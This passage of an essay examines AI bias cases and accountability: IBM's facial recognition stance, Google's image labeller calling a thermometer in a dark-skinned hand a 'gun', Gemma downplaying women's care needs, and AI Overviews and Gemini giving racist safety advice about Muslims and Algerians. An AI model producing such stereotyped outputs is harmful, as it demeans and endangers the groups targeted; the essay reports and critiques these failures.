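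A Quartz journalist infers that the decision was partly due to Gender Shades. Krishna's letter, which the blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints in full, does not mention the study. The post instead attributes the decision to both a moral position and a practical wish to avoid lawsuits and boycotts.

Krishna said he objected to mass surveillance and racial profiling, which greater accuracy would not prevent. Software that reliably recognised Black protesters would be more useful to a police force that wanted to track them. Comparing error rates could not have led IBM to this decision, because the question was whether anyone should use the product for these purposes.

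The withdrawal was narrower than many people had assumed. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a system to match fingerprints, and later faces, for immigration officials and the police. Wilding points out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the system compares one person's photograph with a whole database. In September 2020 IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

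IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the 2020 commitment. He said the system is not general-purpose, nobody uses it for mass surveillance, and it can't accept video, which is normally needed to pick out faces in a crowd. His account fits the wording of Krishna's letter but is hard to reconcile with what IBM wrote three months later. It also doesn't establish whether the system matches the faces of different groups equally well.

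### Google and the thermometer

Hand-held thermometers shaped like pistols became common during the coronavirus pandemic. In April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, tested Google's image-labelling service on pictures of them. Kayser-Bril reports in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that the service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person with a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person.

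The more informative test used a single picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, since two photographs can differ in many ways. Google's service labelled it "gun". When the testers put a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label became "monocular". Three days later Google had changed the service and the "gun" label was gone.

Tracy Frey, a Google director, called the result unacceptable and apologised. She said the service had mislabelled objects as firearms across a range of skin tones, and that Google had not found the errors to be systematically linked to skin colour. At Delft University of Technology, the researcher Agathe Balayn tried several images and thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. She said only more rigorous testing could settle the question.

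AlgorithmWatch showed that a change of colour altered the label on one picture, but not how often this happens. Measuring the frequency would require photographing many hands holding many harmless objects and counting the "gun" labels for each skin tone. Frey gave no figures from Google's own investigation.

Google responded by requiring more confidence before the service labels something a firearm. That reduces false alarms but can leave the underlying bias in place. Suppose the service gives a thermometer a gun score of 0.7 in a dark-skinned hand and 0.3 in a light-skinned one. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the thermometer in the dark-skinned hand is labelled a gun. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 removes that label, but the 0.4 gap remains, so an object that looks slightly more like a gun could still be mislabelled only in a dark-skinned hand.

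Google had made a similar repair before. In 2015 its Photos app labelled pictures of a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, and his friend as gorillas. Google stopped the app from labelling anything a gorilla. Eight years later the app still couldn't find gorillas, according to a *New York Times* article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. After the thermometer case, AlgorithmWatch tested cartoon characters on Google's labelling service. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that in most cases a dark overlay on the skin was enough for the service to label the character as an animal. Frey again called the result unacceptable.

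After 2015, everyone responsible for image labelling at Google must have known that this kind of harm was possible. The later cases most likely happened because Google fixed the label people had complained about and did too little about the cause. This is an inference, and Google may instead have worked hard on the cause and found it difficult to remove.

### Two recent cases

Social workers have begun to use language models to summarise their notes on older people. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, then had several models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference by gender on any measure. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences, larger than those of two models from 2019. Its summaries described men's health problems more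 often and more directly, and played down women's needs more often.

A manager who reads the summary instead of the full record could conclude that a woman needs less help than a man in the same condition. Rickman did not establish that anyone has lost care this way, and he tested a version of Gemma from 2024. But his experiment is a better warning than a benchmark score because he used real records and a task that councils are giving to models. Google reported that Gemma had passed its internal thresholds on WinoBias and BBQ, which test for gender stereotypes but don't involve summarising care records. Google probably either didn't foresee this use or left the testing to whoever would build a product on the model. A council could have found the problem by running the same experiment on its own records.

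The second case concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported on 20 August 2026 that the feature was giving racist answers to people who searched for advice on being alone with members of particular groups. *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (Mitra, 2026) describes an answer that Mitra considered horribly Islamophobic. When he replaced "muslim" in the query with "christian" or "hindu", he did not get the same harmful output.

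In France, the comedian Alicia C'est Tout made a video about bias in Gemini's answers. Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), an article written by AI agents, reports that Gemini suggested charm and conversation to a woman alone with an Italian, and emergency numbers to a woman alone with an Algerian. Euronews' headline, *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026), makes a similar comparison. In *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, Saliou (2026) extended the experiment and found racist bias in OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots too. Le Fil IA also reports that Google admitted the results were not what they should be and promised corrections, and that the same questions were getting neutral answers within days.

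The comedian had in effect run a matched test, a method Google's fairness team had listed among its tools three years earlier. It is not publicly known whether nobody at Google tried it on this kind of question, or somebody did and the company released the feature anyway.

The screenshots are good evidence that Google's AI gave these answers, but poor evidence of how often it did. Mitra notes that other people reported harmful answers about other religions and identities. He thinks the results almost certainly vary by place, time and user, and that Google may also choose at random among several possible answers. A proper test would repeat each question many times from several places.

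Other developers' models probably have the same problem as Google's. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes a study in which the company Giskard tested 23 models in ten languages and found harmful associations in all of them. Giskard specialises in AI safety, so it has a commercial interest in finding faults, but Saliou's results support the same conclusion.

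### What probably went wrong

| Case | What outsiders documented | Likely failure, by inference |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's gender classifier, 2017 | 34.7% errors for darker-skinned women, 0.3% for lighter-skinned men | Group not tested |
| Google's image labels, 2015 onwards | Offensive labels for dark skin, on separate occasions | Earlier results not fully acted on |
| Gemma and care records, 2025 | Women's needs played down more often than men's | Use not foreseen |
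| Google's AI Overviews, 2026 | Different advice when one word changes | Groups not tested on this question, or result not acted on |

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that the company skipped assessment entirely. A failure to imagine the harm best explains what went wrong with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, since its makers apparently didn't consider that equally ill patients might cost different amounts.

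These cases don't show how well companies' assessments work in general. Outsiders who find five serious faults after release can't tell whether the company's reviewers had already caught 95 others or none. Google's decision to stop building custom credit models is one of the few successes that a company has described in any detail, but the only public evidence for it is Google's own account. A company that wants credit for its assessments could publish more about what they prevented.

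### Measuring the wrong thing

Metcalf and colleagues trace many missed harms to the gap between the harm itself and its "impact", which is whatever the people involved agree to measure. In an environmental assessment, a chemist may measure a toxin in groundwater, but the harm is that a child who drinks the water falls ill or struggles at school. Connecting the two takes a doctor and a psychologist as well as a chemist. Regulators once permitted levels of lead that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children, so an assessor who found lead below the limit would have reported an acceptable impact while children were being harmed.

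The child-welfare software in Allegheny County has the same weakness. It predicted whether someone would report a child again and whether officials would place the child in foster care. Metcalf and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks's objection that both outcomes are actions by neighbours and agencies, and neither is the same as abuse. If neighbours report poor families more readily, the software will rate them as higher risk.

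Adding more measurements helps, but assessors still can't know when they have finished. To check that they have found all the harms, they would need to already know what the harms are, which is what they were doing the assessment to find out. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They think it can end only when developers, regulators, independent investigators and affected communities agree that the assessment covers enough, and someone outside the company has the power to demand changes.

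This explanation fits the health-care algorithm very well but hardly fits the thermometer case, because recognizing that a thermometer is not a gun doesn't require a better definition of harm. Metcalf and colleagues also point out that American research on fairness has concentrated on the characteristics covered by US employment law, which leaves out other harms. But that law covers religion and national origin, so the narrow list doesn't explain why Google's AI treated Muslims and Algerians as dangerous. Finding that problem required someone to enter the question, and apparently nobody did so in time, or nobody acted on the answer.

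### Incentives and audit-washing

Selbst's explanation in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2021) fits these cases better. He argues that companies will interpret any assessment rule in light of profit and the fear of lawsuits. Such a rule aims first to make companies consider social harm early and reduce it, which is hard to achieve fully in the short term because companies have discretion. It also aims to produce records of decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from, which can work even if companies comply imperfectly. Over time, keeping such records might also change the industry's culture.

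Google's treatment of the gorilla label is consistent with the first half of his argument. Blocking the word took little work and ended the embarrassment, while retraining the model might have been expensive and might have failed in public. The second half is more hopeful, but it depends on someone outside the company getting the records. If Google wrote down in 2015 why its software confused Black people with gorillas, sharing the document could have helped every other company that labels photographs, whereas keeping it private helped Google at most.

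An assessment can also do harm by reassuring people. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu of the German Marshall Fund warn that vague or badly designed audits can falsely assure people that a company's systems meet proper standards. IBM's 3.46 per cent error rate is an example, even if IBM did not mean to mislead anyone. The figure was correct for the faces IBM counted, but a customer who saw it beside the name of a respected academic test would naturally have thought the problem was almost solved. An auditor can prevent this by publishing the number of people left out of each group along with the error rate for the rest.

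Metcalf and colleagues add that a company that judges its own assessment can gradually redefine the task as ticking a box to say an assessment took place. They still think self-assessment is better than no assessment.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Assessments inside a company depend on employees willing to report unwelcome findings. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades, later joined Google and co-led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Both also helped write the SMACTR paper on internal audits. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and their tendency to reproduce prejudices in their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

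Gebru says that Google fired her after she asked who objected to the paper and why, and offered to discuss a leaving date if the company wouldn't meet her conditions. She had also emailed colleagues to criticise Google's treatment of women and minorities. Google says that she resigned, because she had set conditions for staying that it chose not to meet. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote that she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

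Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts Timnit Gebru's departure had raised among staff and promised a review. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell too, saying she had copied confidential files out of the company.

The dispute concerned an academic paper, so it is not evidence that Google suppressed an assessment of a product. Dean's criticisms may also have been fair. But either way, a prominent internal critic objected to her managers' decision and was out of the company within days. Other employees could easily conclude that keeping quiet was safer, much as some of the industry researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed had done. After nearly ten years of reporting on AI, Metz (2021) wrote in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* that technology companies are reluctant to acknowledge bias in their work. Outside advisers are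 harder to punish than employees, but Google's roundtable of experts has no veto.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best evidence supports giving outsiders access. Buolamwini and Gebru could test three products because the companies sold them to any developer. Researchers who run such tests may still break a company's terms of service or risk prosecution under US computer-crime law, and legislators could protect them with little downside. But an outsider who can only send in pictures and read the labels can't tell why the software fails, and Metcalf and colleagues stress that such an auditor has no power to change it. Some systems are also much harder to test. An outsider would have to send the retail chain's CV screener hundreds of fictitious applications and wait to see who got an interview.

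Publishing audit results helps most when the publisher names the companies. Gender Shades borrowed a procedure from computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw warns the company privately, gives it time to respond and then tells the public. IBM released its new version 66 days after the warning, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. Naming several rivals at once probably increased the pressure, since none of them would want to be the last to improve. Companies have much less reason to publish unflattering results about themselves, and few employers have posted audits even under New York City's law.

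The evidence that complaint channels work is poor. Google corrected the thermometer label after AlgorithmWatch's experiment spread on Twitter, and the AI Overviews after the press and a popular comedian took up the story. A person who fills in a feedback form can't count on the same attention. When New York State's auditors phoned in test complaints about hiring software, most never reached the department responsible. Raji also told Kayser-Bril that by the time someone complains, a biased model has often already affected many people. A company could make its channel more credible by publishing how many complaints about bias it receives, how quickly it answers them and what it changes.

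Incident databases would let developers learn from one another's failures, as airlines do from accident reports, but they depend heavily on journalists. *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias* (2023), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, has a summary written by AI and covers the gorilla case eight years after it happened. The entry would give engineers a good reason to test image labellers on dark skin before every release, although knowing about its own mistake in 2015 did not prevent Google's later ones.

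A database built from news reports is also likely to miss the harms that are hardest to see. Alciné could post a photo of his screen, but a woman whose CV scored just below the retail chain's cut-off has no such evidence to share. Unless the chain has to report its own test results, journalists are unlikely to hear about her.
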